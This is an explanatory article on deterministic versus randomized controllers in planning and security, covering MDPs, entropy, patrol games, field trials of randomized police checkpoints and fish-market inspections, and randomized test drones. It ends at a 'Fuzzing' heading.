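# Predictable controllers as a safety concern, and how controlled randomness is measured

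## What makes a controller predictable

A controller, usually called a policy in the mathematics of planning, is a rule for choosing what a machine does in each situation. Under a deterministic policy, the machine takes the same action every time it is in the same situation. A randomized policy assigns a probability to each available action, and the machine chooses among them at random using those probabilities.

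Predictability is useful in most machines, since engineers can check a lift or a pump far more easily if it always responds the same way. It becomes a safety concern when somebody can benefit from knowing what the machine will do next. Paruchuri, Tambe and colleagues, in *Security in Multiagent Systems by Policy Randomization*, give the example of security inspections at seaports and airports, where an attacker who watches a fixed schedule for long enough can learn it and plan around it. Predictability can also do harm without an attacker. A predictable controller that drives a test may keep exercising the same small part of the system under test, and one that models another agent may predict a single course of action when the agent actually takes several.

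### The delivery drone as a decision problem

*Entropy-Guided Control Improvisation* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Junges and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a delivery drone that must visit four houses, in any order, within ten minutes and without crashing. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, which here means the drone's position, the houses it has visited and the time left. An action is a move the controller can make in that state, such as flying north.

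The standard model for such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the controller picks an action, and the next state is random, with known probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. For example, a gust might hold the drone in place one time in twenty, regardless of how it got there. Each step also carries a reward or a penalty, and the planner looks for the policy with the best expected total. If the process never ends, planners usually multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, to keep the total finite.

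A policy can depend on the whole history, not just the current state. For example, the drone may go left today because it went right yesterday. Policies that depend only on the current state are called Markov or memoryless policies.

A stochastic game extends an MDP by adding a second player, possibly hostile, who controls some of the states and chooses the actions there. Suppose that another company's drone serves the same four houses. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues describe several ways to model it. The planner might assume only that the other drone goes round clockwise or anticlockwise and may turn back at any time. The second player then chooses the drone's moves freely, and a safe plan has to work against the worst of them. If flight records suggest that the drone turns back at each house with a fixed probability, the planner can model its moves as chance in an ordinary MDP. If there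 are too few records to estimate the probability exactly, the planner can specify an interval and let the second player choose the value within it. This last model is a stochastic game that includes both chance and an opponent.

### Why planning returns deterministic policies

Many different controllers would satisfy the drone's instructions, but planning software typically returns only one, and it is often deterministic. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues remark that the drone may then fly the same path through the workspace every time.

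The reason lies in the Bellman equation, on which most planning methods rest. It defines the value V of a state s by looking one step ahead:

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

Here P is the probability of reaching the next state s′, r is the reward for the step, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The value of a state is therefore the immediate reward from the best action plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. Suppose the drone is at a junction where going clockwise gives a 0.9 chance of finishing on time and going anticlockwise gives 0.8. A controller that goes clockwise with probability q succeeds with probability 0.9q + 0.8(1 − q), which is 0.85 for a fair coin and reaches 0.9 only when q = 1. The value of a randomized choice is a weighted average of the values of the deterministic choices, so it cannot exceed the best of them.

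*Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues, 2026) cites the textbook result that an MDP with finitely many states and actions and a single discounted objective always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and memoryless. Linear programming, another standard method, also gives a deterministic policy. Its unknowns are the expected number of times the controller takes each action in each state. Dividing each number by the total for its state gives the probability of taking that action there. Paruchuri and colleagues note that at the optimum these probabilities are 0 or 1.

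Under the theorem, a randomized policy can still do as well as the best deterministic one. If both directions gave the drone a 0.9 chance, any mixture of them would also give 0.9. But the mixture would score no higher on the objective, and software that keeps the first best action it finds will send the drone the same way each time.

The averaging argument requires a single objective that is an expected total. With two objectives, randomizing can help. Feinstein and colleagues give a process with one real decision, left or right, in which each direction incurs a different kind of cost. With a discount factor of 0.9, each deterministic policy incurs a cost of 9 of one kind and none of the other. Choosing by a fair coin flip gives an expected cost of 4.5 of each kind. No deterministic policy achieves that balance or reduces both costs below 4.5.

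Main and Randour (2025), in *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*, give the everyday example of a commuter who can cycle or take a train that a strike often delays. The commuter wants a better than 90% chance of reaching work within 40 time units and an average journey below 27. No deterministic plan meets both goals, but choosing randomly between "always take the train" and "try the train twice, then cycle" does, given suitable probabilities. A mixed strategy like this one makes a random choice once at the start and follows it for the whole journey. In an MDP, any mixed strategy can reproduce the behaviour of any policy that randomises at each step, and vice versa, provided that memory is unlimited. Main and Randour conclude that, for many objectives, randomness is useful only for balancing several payoffs.

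An objective can also concern the probabilities themselves. In *Entropy Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, Akshay, Goyal and colleagues (2026) look for policies that keep the spread of the probability distribution over a system's states under a threshold. In one of their examples, a policy that takes a certain action with probability 7/10 meets the threshold, while neither of the two deterministic policies does. The averaging argument fails here because spread is a property of the whole distribution, and a single run has no spread to average.

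A controller facing an opponent does not always need to randomize. Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2024), in *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games*, report that in finite games where the players take turns and one tries to reach a target, both have optimal strategies that are deterministic and memoryless. The opponent sees each move before replying, so the controller gains nothing by randomizing. The result does not extend to games where both sides move simultaneously, for which Kiefer and colleagues call deterministic strategies useless. A patrol and an intruder are closer to the simultaneous game, since neither sees the other's next move before making its own. Optimal patrols do randomize, and Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues point out that this follows from the objectives, without a separate requirement for randomness. In an ordinary MDP with one reward,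 a designer who wants a randomized controller has to require randomness explicitly.

### How much randomness: Shannon entropy

Asking for randomness requires a way to state how much. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 in his theory of communication. It starts from the surprise of a single outcome, −log p, where p is the outcome's probability. A certain outcome has zero surprise, and the surprise grows as the outcome becomes rarer. Entropy is the average surprise:

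H = −Σ p log p

Each side of a fair coin has a surprise of −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit, so the coin's entropy is 1 bit. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, heads has a surprise of 0.152 bits and tails 3.32 bits, so the entropy is the weighted average, 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.469 bits. Base 2 logarithms give entropy in bits and natural logarithms give it in nats, with 1 bit equal to about 0.693 nats. Control engineers often prefer nats because the formulas are simpler, but the choice only changes the scale.

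Entropy ranges from zero, when one outcome is certain, to log n, when all n possible outcomes are equally likely. The drone can visit four houses in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. The entropy of its route is zero if it always flies the same order, and log₂ 24, or about 4.58 bits, if it picks one of the 24 at random with equal probability.

The entropy of each decision taken separately may not show how predictable a controller is over a sequence of decisions. Suppose a drone turns left or right at each of four junctions on its round. It could toss a fair coin at every junction, or toss one coin in the morning and turn the same way all day. The chance of a left turn at any given junction is one half under both policies, but the entropy of the whole sequence of turns is 4 bits under the first policy and 1 bit under the second. Under the second policy, a bystander who has seen the first turn of the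 day knows all the rest.

Paruchuri and colleagues give the entropy of a distribution as a lower bound on the expected number of probes an observer needs to identify the outcome. If each probe is a yes-or-no question, identifying one of the 24 equally likely orders takes about 4.67 questions on average under the best scheme, just above the bound of 4.58. The bound is loose for the 90/10 coin, which has an entropy of 0.469 bits but still takes one question to identify with certainty. An observer who can't ask questions and bets on heads will be right nine times in ten, which is why some work on security uses other measures, such as min-entropy, that track the success of a single best guess.

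### Three meanings of "predictable"

People call a controller predictable for at least three reasons, and one can apply without the others.

Paruchuri and colleagues assume that the observer is an adversary who knows the agent's policy and can estimate its current state. The adversary may have learned the policy by watching for a long time or through espionage. These are worst-case assumptions, and they argue that a weaker adversary will in general leave the agent safer.

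A controller can also be predictable in the sense that an observer can name its next action. An observer who knows the policy and the state can do this if the policy is deterministic, but not if it is randomized. If the drone's operator published a rule that a fair coin decides between clockwise and anticlockwise, even the best-informed observer would guess the direction wrong half the time. Paruchuri and colleagues describe a contest of this kind, in which the adversary already knows the policy and has to guess the exact action. A secret timetable, by contrast, prevents outsiders from naming the next flight on the first day, but they can name it once they have recorded flights for a few weeks.

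The third meaning is bias. A policy is biased if it favours some acceptable behaviours over others for no reason in the task. Suppose that all 24 orders of visiting the houses fit within the ten minutes. The drone with the published coin flies only two of them, clockwise and anticlockwise. Its next direction is as hard to predict as a choice between two directions can be, but its policy is heavily biased. Suppose instead that the operator publishes a list of all 24 orders and the drone works through it, one a day, starting again at the end. Over a full cycle this controller favours no order, but anyone with a copy of the list can predict tomorrow's route. Entropy alone does not distinguish these meanings, because a figure in bits is meaningful only once someone has specified whose uncertainty it measures and about what.

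### What patrolling, testing and prediction require

A patrol needs to be unpredictable, so that even an intruder who knows the policy should be unable to name the guard's next move. A test needs variety, because it should put the system through many different situations, and surprise as such adds little. The published list of 24 orders would therefore serve a tester quite well, provided that nobody tunes the system under test to the list. Prediction needs probabilities that match what happens. If the rival drone turns back at one house in ten, a good model of it gives turning back a probability of 0.1, and that choice has an entropy of 0.469 bits. A deterministic model in which the drone never turns back is wrong. A fair coin is also wrong as a model, although it is more random and would make a better patrol.

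Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues consider predictable or biased controllers undesirable in patrolling, testing, behaviour prediction and planning on idealized models. In the last case, a policy may rely on a quirk of the model that the real world lacks. For all four, they propose measuring randomness by causal entropy, a form of entropy suited to choices an agent makes before later events are known.

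## Patrolling: how an observer exploits a fixed route

A guard who walks the same route every night leaves each building unwatched at times that a patient burglar can learn. Paruchuri and colleagues describe a larger version, in which drones watch over a region during a humanitarian crisis and somebody on the ground wants to disrupt food convoys or shoot the drones down. The planner doesn't know who these people are or what they are capable of, but they can see the drones and keep away from their route. The argument for randomizing such a patrol has five steps:

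1. The adversary can learn the patrol's policy.
2. The adversary knows the patrol's current state.
3. If the policy is deterministic, the policy and the state together give the patrol's next action.
4. Knowing the next action lets the adversary do harm.
5. The patrol can randomize its actions and still do its job.

The step about deterministic policies is true by definition. The others are claims about the world, and each of them can fail.

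The first two steps are the worst-case assumptions of Paruchuri and colleagues, who describe several ways an adversary could know the patrol's state. Where everyone can observe the whole situation, the adversary can see the patrol's state directly. Where the patrol acts on its own sensor readings, the adversary has to estimate what the patrol believes, which it could do by tapping the sensors, working out the likely readings from a model of them, or carrying similar sensors in the same place. A patrol built for such a capable adversary may not be the best one against a weaker adversary, against which a fixed route is sometimes best.

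Too much randomness can stop the patrol from doing its job. A drone that picks its directions at random will survey less ground than one on the best route, so Paruchuri and colleagues set a minimum expected reward and randomize only as far as that minimum allows. In a team, drones that randomize separately may also get in each other's way or all fly to the same sector.

### What an attack on each target would cost

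Suppose one guard protects two targets and can be at only one of them. The defender loses 3 if an attack on the larger target succeeds, 1 if an attack on the smaller one succeeds, and nothing if the attacked target is guarded. The attacker knows the guard's probabilities but not where the guard is tonight. If the guard is at the larger target with probability p, the defender loses 3(1 − p) on average from an attack there and p from an attack on the smaller target. The attacker chooses the target with the greater average loss.

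| Guard's policy | Average loss if the attacker picks the larger target | Average loss if the attacker picks the smaller target | Loss to an informed attacker | Entropy of the guard's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always at the larger target | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |
| Fair coin | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 bit |
| Larger target with probability 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.811 bits |

The fair coin is the most random policy available, but it is the worst of the three because it leaves the larger target unguarded half the time. The best policy makes the two losses equal, so 3(1 − p) = p and p = 0.75. Randomizing beats the fixed guard only if p is between 2/3 and 1, so a defender who ignores the targets' values when randomizing can easily do worse than one who never moves.

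The benefit of randomizing also shrinks as the targets become less equal in value. With possible losses of 100 and 1, a guard who always stays at the more valuable target loses 1, while a guard who randomizes optimally stays there 99% of the time and loses 0.99 on average.

All these figures are for an attacker who has learned the policy. An attacker who knows nothing about it and goes for the larger target always fails against the fixed guard, but causes the defender an average loss of 0.75 under the best mixture.

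### Public probabilities and a secret draw

Game theorists call a contest of this kind a Stackelberg game. One player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, observes it and chooses the best reply. Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, in *An Efficient Heuristic Approach for Security Against Multiple Adversaries*, apply the model to a security robot that patrols a group of houses. The robot commits to a probability for each route. A robber who watches long enough can learn how often the robot visits each house, but not which route it will take on a given night.

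Committing in public can be better for the leader than choosing in secret. Paruchuri and colleagues show this with a game in which the leader has two moves and the follower has three. Each cell gives the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

| | Follower plays 1 | Follower plays 2 | Follower plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader plays 1 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 | 3, 10 |
| Leader plays 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 5, 0 |

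If both players choose at the same moment, the only Nash equilibrium, meaning an outcome where neither gains by changing its own choice alone, is for both to play 2, which gives each of them 2. Suppose instead that the leader commits to choosing its move by a fair coin flip. The follower expects 2.5 from its move 1, 1 from move 2 and 5 from move 3, so it plays 3, and the leader averages 4. If the follower kept playing 3, the leader could get 5 by playing 2 every time, but a follower who expected this would switch to its own move 2, and the leader would get only 2.

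The leader can do better than a fair coin by playing move 1 only about one time in six. The follower prefers move 3 whenever the leader plays move 1 more often than that. At exactly one in six, the follower is indifferent between moves 2 and 3, and if it then chooses the one that suits the leader, the leader averages 4.67. As in the two-target game, the best probabilities depend on the payoffs and are less random than a fair coin.

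The defender in the two-target game could publicly announce that it guards the larger target three nights in four without helping the attacker, because the defender loses 0.75 on average whichever target is attacked. To carry out this policy, the defender only needs to draw each night from a bag of four slips of paper, three of them marked with the larger target. Paruchuri and colleagues propose a method that restricts the defender to probabilities of this kind, whole multiples of 1/k for some chosen k, because real organisations can understand them and carry them out.

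If a clerk leaks the result of each night's draw, however, the attacker hits the smaller target on three nights in four, causing a loss of 1, and the larger target on the fourth, causing a loss of 3. The average loss is 1.5 a night, while a guard who always stays at the larger target loses only 1. A defender who can't keep the draws secret would therefore do better not to randomize.

Randomizing also makes the policy slower to learn. An observer will notice within a few nights that a guard never moves. If the guard's position is random, an observer needs about 300 nights to estimate a probability of 0.75 to within five percentage points at 95% confidence, and still won't know where the guard will be on a given night.

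### Four sites and a three-step attack

Timing matters because most patrols move. Suppose a guard checks one of four sites at each step and can get from any site to any other in one step. An attack takes three steps and fails if the guard checks the attacked site during any of them.

A guard on the fixed cycle A, B, C, D returns to A on the fourth step after leaving it. If an attack takes three steps, the guard never catches an attacker who starts at A as the guard leaves. An attacker who can't tell where the guard is and starts at an arbitrary moment is caught with probability 0.75, because the guard checks three of the four sites in any three steps.

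If the guard instead chooses each site independently and uniformly at random, with repeats allowed, the chance of missing a given site three times in a row is (3/4)³, or 0.422. The guard therefore catches any attacker with probability 0.578, no matter what the attacker has seen.

The fixed cycle is the better patrol against blind attackers, but it catches none of those who can time their attack. If a share s of attackers can time it, the cycle catches 0.75(1 − s) of all attackers, which drops below 0.578 once s passes about 23%. To choose between the two patrols, a planner has to estimate s.

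An attacker can become that well informed in two ways. If the guard starts the cycle at A at eight o'clock every night, anybody who has learned the timetable needs only a watch to know where the guard is. The argument then needs only its first premise, that the adversary can learn the policy, because anyone who knows the policy can work out the state. If the guard starts each night at a random site, the attacker has to see the guard as well as know the timetable. An attacker with a clear view may not even need the timetable, because striking just as the guard leaves is an obvious tactic and always works against this cycle.

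Steve Alpern, Alec Morton and Katerina Papadaki studied the blind attacker in *Patrolling Games* (2011). In their model, the patroller moves along the links of a network, and the attacker picks a site and a starting time without seeing the patroller. If a closed tour visits each of the n sites exactly once, and an attack takes m steps, with m no greater than n, the highest probability of catching the attacker that the patroller can guarantee is m/n. Walking the tour from a random starting point achieves this, even if the attacker knows the tour. No patrol can do better against a blind attacker, because the patroller can check at most m sites in m steps and the attacker can pick a site uniformly at random. For four sites and an attack of three steps, the probability is 3/4.

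In *Patrol Scheduling Against Adversaries with Varying Attack Durations*, Yang, Tsai and colleagues (2019) model an attacker who decides how long to stay. The attacker knows the patrol policy in every version of the model, but may see the guard arrive at any site, see only the guard leaving the chosen site, or see nothing. The attacker collects a gain at each step and incurs a penalty when the guard arrives. Yang and colleagues find that a fixed cycle is an optimal patrol when the attacker sees nothing and faces no penalty, the gain per step is constant, and travel times are equal, at least among patrols whose next move depends only on the current site.

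Their formulas explain the four-site example if the attacker gains h per step. With no penalty for meeting the guard, a blind attacker lasts 2.5 steps on average against the cycle and 4 against the random jumps. An attacker who starts as the guard leaves lasts 4 steps on average against either patrol. Randomness therefore doesn't help the defender when the attacker faces no penalty.

A penalty M for being caught changes this. If the guard follows the cycle, an attacker who sees the guard leave can stay for three steps, gain 3h and leave before the guard returns, however large M is. If the guard jumps at random, the attacker has a one in four chance of being caught at each step, so each step is worth h − M/4 to an attacker who is still at the site. No attack is worth starting once M exceeds 4h. Yang and colleagues also conclude, more generally, that a more random schedule helps to deter the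 attacker when penalties are high.

### Randomized schedules in use

Several security services have used such schedules. *Coordinating Randomized Policies for Increasing Security of Agent Systems* (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues) describes ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes), which the police at Los Angeles International Airport have used since August 2007. The airport has too few officers to staff a checkpoint on every approach road at all times, and anyone can drive past regularly and note which roads are open. ARMOR chooses the checkpoints, and the routes of the dog patrols inside the terminals, by solving a Stackelberg game. Its inputs include the number of checkpoints and their hours, traffic patterns, and estimates of how much an attacker would lose by getting caught and how appealing each target is.

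The game includes several types of attacker because the police don't know who might attack. Someone has to give ARMOR a probability for each type and a payoff for each outcome, and errors in these estimates can make a published randomized schedule less effective. In the two-target game, a defender who wrongly believed that both targets were worth the same would choose the fair coin and lose 1.5, twice the minimum.

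ARMOR's developers measured how fast their algorithms run and what rewards they earn in model games. CREATE's *Security via Strategic Randomization*, a project page from a research centre at the University of Southern California, describes the checkpoints as a trial and the dog patrols as still to come. It gives no figures for arrests, crimes or attacks. Attack figures would be hard to interpret, because attacks on any one airport are so rare that years without one would prove little. Evidence about whether unpredictability changes what offenders do has to come from offences that are common enough to count. Yang and colleagues list other uses of ARMOR's approach, including schedules for the US Federal Air Marshals, port patrols by the US Coast Guard and ranger patrols against poachers in Uganda.

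### Rotating checkpoints in Rajasthan

*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial of drink-driving checkpoints at 223 police stations in Rajasthan, India, run in two rounds in 2010 and 2011. The local police chief first ranked the three best places to catch drunk drivers. At 75 stations, the police then held every checkpoint at the best place, as far as possible on the same day of the week. At 72 stations, they moved among all three places on random days. The other 76 stations served as controls. Stations in the first two groups ran one to three checkpoints a week, from seven to ten in the evening, for one to three months. Drivers had little earlier experience of checkpoints. Surveyors who visited control stations on 925 nights saw a checkpoint on only seven of them.

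Over the campaign and the 90 days after it, night-time accidents fell by 17% and night-time deaths by 25% across all stations that ran checkpoints. Most of the effect came from stations that rotated their checkpoints, where accidents fell by 35% and deaths by 36%. The estimates for fixed checkpoints were smaller, and neither was statistically significant. The difference between rotating and fixed checkpoints is significant for accidents (p = 0.013) but not for deaths (p = 0.487). The paper's abstract gives 17% and 25% as the effects of rotating checkpoints, but in the results these figures are for both kinds combined.

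At the fixed stations, the more often the police held checkpoints, the fewer drunk drivers they caught per night. Rotating stations had no such decline, even though they held many of their checkpoints at places the police chief considered less promising. Banerjee and colleagues infer that drivers were avoiding the fixed checkpoints by taking other roads, and that rotation left them no safe road to switch to.

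To estimate how quickly drivers learn, Banerjee and colleagues fitted a model in which each driver holds a belief about the chance of meeting a checkpoint on each road and updates it after every trip. A driver starts as if they had already made n trips and met a checkpoint on a of them, so their starting belief is a/n. After one more trip, it becomes (a + 1)/(n + 1) if they met a checkpoint and a/(n + 1) if they did not. For the second-best road, the estimated starting belief is about 12%, with n about eight. Meeting a checkpoint on the next trip raises the belief to about 22%, and not meeting one lowers it to about 11%. For the other two roads, the starting beliefs carried almost no weight, so a trip or two was enough to replace them.

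This is evidence from ordinary drivers for the first premise of the argument for randomizing, which had been assumed of a terrorist. The researchers also planned one last checkpoint at every station for the week after the campaign, always at the second-best place. Police at the fixed stations caught 32% fewer drunk drivers there than police at control stations, even though they had never held a checkpoint at that place before. The simple argument predicts an increase, because drunk drivers avoiding the best road should have moved to the second-best one. At stations that had rotated their checkpoints, police caught 63% fewer than at control stations. Banerjee and colleagues explain that a driver who met a checkpoint on the main road also came to fear the second road. Only about 60% of stations carried out this last check, so the two percentages are less secure than the accident figures.

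The trial's rotating checkpoints also differed from the fixed ones in two ways, since they were harder to predict and covered three roads instead of one. No station visited the three roads in a published order, which would have kept the wider coverage while making the checkpoints predictable. The comparison shows that a single fixed checkpoint is a poor use of police time on these roads, but it does not separate the value of unpredictability from the value of covering more roads.

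### Inspections in Chilean fish markets

In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) varied the inspection schedule. Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake each September, while the fish reproduce. Consumers buy most hake at street markets, where stallholders travel in groups, called circuits, among several neighbourhoods on set days of the week. In September 2015, government inspectors visited 83 circuits, chosen at random from 106. They followed a regular weekly timetable in 39 and came on randomly chosen days in the other 44. A vendor caught with hake lost the fish and paid a 200-dollar fine, about two weeks' earnings. To measure sales without alerting anyone, the researchers sent trained shoppers who posed as customers and asked for hake.

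Predictable visits cut the share of stalls offering hake by 6.0 percentage points compared with markets that had no inspections, but this estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Unpredictable visits cut the share by 19.2 points. The difference between the two schedules is significant (p = 0.036), although both estimates have wide margins of error.

Vendors inspected on a regular timetable worked out which market the inspectors visited and sold their hake at the others. When Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak compared the same vendor across different markets and weekdays, they found more illegal sales and less effort to hide them where no inspector had come. They treat this only as supporting evidence because the inspection service chose which markets to visit within a circuit, partly for its own convenience. As in Rajasthan, the random schedule both surprised people and sent inspectors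 to more places.

Besides the inspection schedule, the vendors learned how to avoid fines. Some kept hake in a cooler behind the stall and sold it to customers who asked. Others put fresh hake on ice and claimed to have frozen it in August, before the ban, and inspectors rarely fined them for it. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas were hiding it or passing it off as frozen. In Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model, vendors learn from each visit both how likely the next one is and how to get through it without a fine.

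A randomized schedule hides when an inspector will come, but that doesn't deter a vendor who knows the inspector never opens the cooler. This could explain why hake sales fell less on circuits that inspectors visited twice a week (7.0 points) than on circuits they visited once a week (16.2 points). The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.280), so it may be chance.

### The case for announcing

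The economist Edward Lazear argued in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006) that keeping patrol locations secret can be the wrong choice. If a few police cars patrol a long road network and nobody knows where they are, the chance of a fine at any spot may be too small to slow anyone down. If the police announce where the cars will be, drivers will at least obey the limit there.

The model in *Slippery Fish* leads to the same conclusion under stated conditions. Suppose a vendor earns 100 from selling illegal fish and the fine is 400. A vendor who knows the odds stops selling when the chance of inspection exceeds 0.25. If inspectors have enough time for a total probability of 0.4 across two markets, splitting it evenly gives each market a 0.2 chance of inspection, and vendors sell at both. Concentrating on one market stops sales there. With a total of 0.6, an even split gives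 each market a 0.3 chance and stops sales at both. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak prove more generally that with plenty of capacity the unpredictable schedule is best in the long run, and with little capacity it is better to concentrate on one market. In the short run, before vendors have learned the odds, the unpredictable schedule does better in their simulations under most assumptions.

In the two-target game, announcing the guard's position raised the loss from 0.75 to at least 1 because the single attacker goes wherever the guard is not, so protecting one place just sends the attack to the other. Lazear's roads, by contrast, each have their own drivers, and a driver who slows down at an announced spot is a gain even if everyone else carries on as before. Announcing therefore works best when offenders are many and tied to their places, and worst when one determined attacker can choose among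 all the targets, which is the case airport security has to plan for.

An authority can also use Stackelberg commitment by announcing the campaign but keeping the randomly drawn locations secret. Banerjee and colleagues used their fitted model to simulate campaigns with 20 checkpoints per station. The best unannounced campaign spreads the checkpoints over 100 days, with eight on the main road and twelve on the other two, and cuts drunk driving by 67%. Announcing the start of the campaign raises the reduction to 72%, with the same split across roads.

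If drivers begin with accurate beliefs about how the police behave, the best unannounced campaign in the simulation becomes short and concentrated, with 90% of the checkpoints on the main road over 20 days, and drunk driving falls by 97%. The remaining 10% still matter because drivers who knew that the police never checked the other roads would move there at once. These percentages come from a model fitted to one campaign in a place with almost no previous enforcement, and nobody has tested the concentrated version in the field. But they suggest that how widely to spread checkpoints depends on what offenders already believe, which a planner can learn only by studying the offenders.

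### Random policies that attackers still beat

The fair coin in the two-target game is as random as a policy can be, yet an informed attacker does twice as much damage against it as against the best mixture. Policies far too complicated to write down in a table can have the same weakness. When one player's policy is fixed, the opponent can treat its random choices as chance and faces an ordinary Markov decision process. The opponent can then use standard learning methods to search for the best way to beat that policy.

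In *Adversarial Policies* (2020), Adam Gleave and colleagues trained attackers against simulated humanoid robots that had learned to wrestle and to block each other's way. The robots' policies were randomized, and the attackers could observe only the actions drawn from them. The attackers still learned to win reliably, often by moving in strange ways that confused their opponents rather than by playing the game well.

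Wang, Gleave and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), trained an attacker against KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human. The attacker won more than 97% of its games. Its main trick is to draw KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capture the ring, a danger KataGo misjudges. Expert human players have since copied the trick without help from a computer.

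Tom Tseng and colleagues tried three ways to defend the Go program KataGo in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They trained it on positions from known attacks, trained it repeatedly against new attackers, and replaced its neural network with one of a different design. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. KataGo misjudges certain positions, and choosing its moves more randomly would not correct this. It would mostly make the program play worse.

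## Testing: how a biased test controller misses faults

Engineers want to find a weakness like KataGo's before an attacker does. If a machine shares its surroundings with other machines, the search may require a second controller to act as the others. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues give the example of a regulator certifying a new delivery drone that flies around four houses. The regulator wants to know whether the drone still delivers its packages safely when another drone serves the same houses, so it builds a controller for a test drone and flies the two together.

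The test drone must satisfy three constraints. It must never collide with the new drone, which is a hard constraint because it must hold on every run. It must visit all four houses within ten minutes with probability at least 0.8, which is a soft constraint because it only has to hold with a given probability. The randomness constraint requires it to behave as unpredictably as possible while satisfying the other two.

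The randomness constraint is there to vary the test, not to fool anyone. If the test drone flew only the route that planning software typically returns, the regulator would learn only how the new drone copes with that route. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues want the test drone to show many behaviours that satisfy the other two constraints, and to favour none of them for reasons outside the specification.

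### A test drone that keeps its distance

The regulator's choice of model for the new drone affects how varied the tests can be. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues warn that treating the new drone as an opponent that may turn back at any moment leads to a bad set of tests. The test drone stays away from any place where a sudden turn could cause a collision, but a regulator would expect to find faults in close encounters. A new drone that fails to give way could pass because the test drone never puts it in a position where it has to give way.

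Flight records can allow the test drone to fly less cautiously. Suppose that, in these records, the new drone turns back only at houses, and only 2% of the time. The test drone can then safely fly closer to it between houses, where it never turns. It can also use plans that occasionally miss the deadline, because the new drone seldom turns back. For example, a plan might finish on time unless the new drone turns back at one of its four houses. A planner that treats the new drone as an opponent discards this plan, because an opponent could always make it fail. But if the chance of turning back is 2% at each house, the plan succeeds with probability 0.98⁴, or about 0.92, which is well above the required 0.8.

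The regulator may not know that the figure is 2%. Measuring it precisely would take many flights, which Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues point out would defeat the purpose of the test. Their experiments use an interval from 1% to 2%, and its worst value would leave the plan above at 0.92. If the records supported only an interval from 0 to 10%, the worst case would be 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The planner would then discard the plan again, so a regulator that knows less about the new drone ends up with a narrower range of tests.

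A hard constraint must always hold, so even a one-in-a-million chance of a collision violates it. For simplicity, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues moved collision avoidance into the soft constraint in their experiments. That is harmless in simulation, but a regulator flying real drones might not accept it. The experiments produced controllers that meet their specifications and measured how long the computation takes. They did not measure how many faults such controllers find, so the case for using them in testing is supported by reasoning and not by experimental results.

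### Five faulty behaviours in a hundred

Suppose the test drone has 100 acceptable behaviours, and five of them trigger a fault in the new drone every time. Nobody knows which five. The regulator can run only 20 flights.

| How the regulator chooses the flights | Chance of finding the fault in 20 flights | Flights needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| One behaviour, picked at random and then repeated | 0.05 | No number is enough |
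| Independent draws, all 100 behaviours equally likely | 0.64 | 59 |
| Independent draws, the five faulty behaviours having 0.5% between them | 0.095 | 598 |
| A list of different behaviours, picked at random | 0.68 | 45 |

A single uniform draw misses the fault with probability 0.95, so 20 draws all miss it with probability 0.95²⁰, or 0.36. When the faulty behaviours have a combined probability of only 0.5%, 20 draws all miss with probability 0.995²⁰, or 0.905. The list does slightly better than the uniform draws because no flight repeats a behaviour.

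The biased generator would look almost perfectly random to anyone who checked only its entropy. If the other 95 behaviours share the remaining 99.5% equally, its entropy is 6.59 bits, and the maximum for 100 behaviours is 6.64. Yet the uniform generator is nearly seven times as likely to find the fault. Entropy is an average over all the behaviours, so making five of them very rare barely changes it.

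Capping the probability of each behaviour has the same weakness. *Reactive Control Improvisation* (Fremont and Seshia, 2018) specifies randomness with such a cap. If the cap were 1/95, the generator could still leave out all five faulty behaviours. To prevent this, a tester needs to set a minimum probability for every behaviour. If each one had at least 0.5%, 20 draws would find the fault with probability at least about 0.40.

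As with the 24 delivery orders, the regulator could publish the list of different behaviours, and the list would still provide the variety testing needs. Unpredictability matters only when the tested system or its builders can recognise or anticipate the test.

Random draws still have practical advantages over a list, partly because real machines have far more than 100 behaviours. Fremont and Seshia built a controller for a patrol drone that has to visit four places on a 7 by 7 grid within 30 moves while avoiding another drone. None of its possible flights has a probability above 2.2 × 10⁻¹², so there must be at least 450 billion of them. A controller can draw from that many without storing them, and it will almost never draw the same one twice, so the list's small advantage disappears. A test drone also has to react to the other drone as it flies, so instead of recorded routes the regulator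 would need a list of complete plans, each with a response to everything the other drone might do.

The table assumes that the new drone responds the same way each time, but many systems don't. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) examined eight openly available autopilots for cars and found that most lacked two kinds of consistency that test methods usually assume. An autopilot that passed a difficult test could fail an easier one, and an autopilot that completed a manoeuvre could fail when the test began partway through it. A tester who tries only the hardest cases, or only complete manoeuvres, will miss such faults.

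If each of the five faulty behaviours triggered the fault only half the time, the uniform draws would find it with probability 0.40 and the list with probability 0.41. Repeating a behaviour could then reveal a fault that an earlier flight missed. But a regulator who flew a single behaviour 20 times would still have only a 0.05 chance of finding the fault, because 95 of the 100 behaviours never trigger it.

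### Fuzzing

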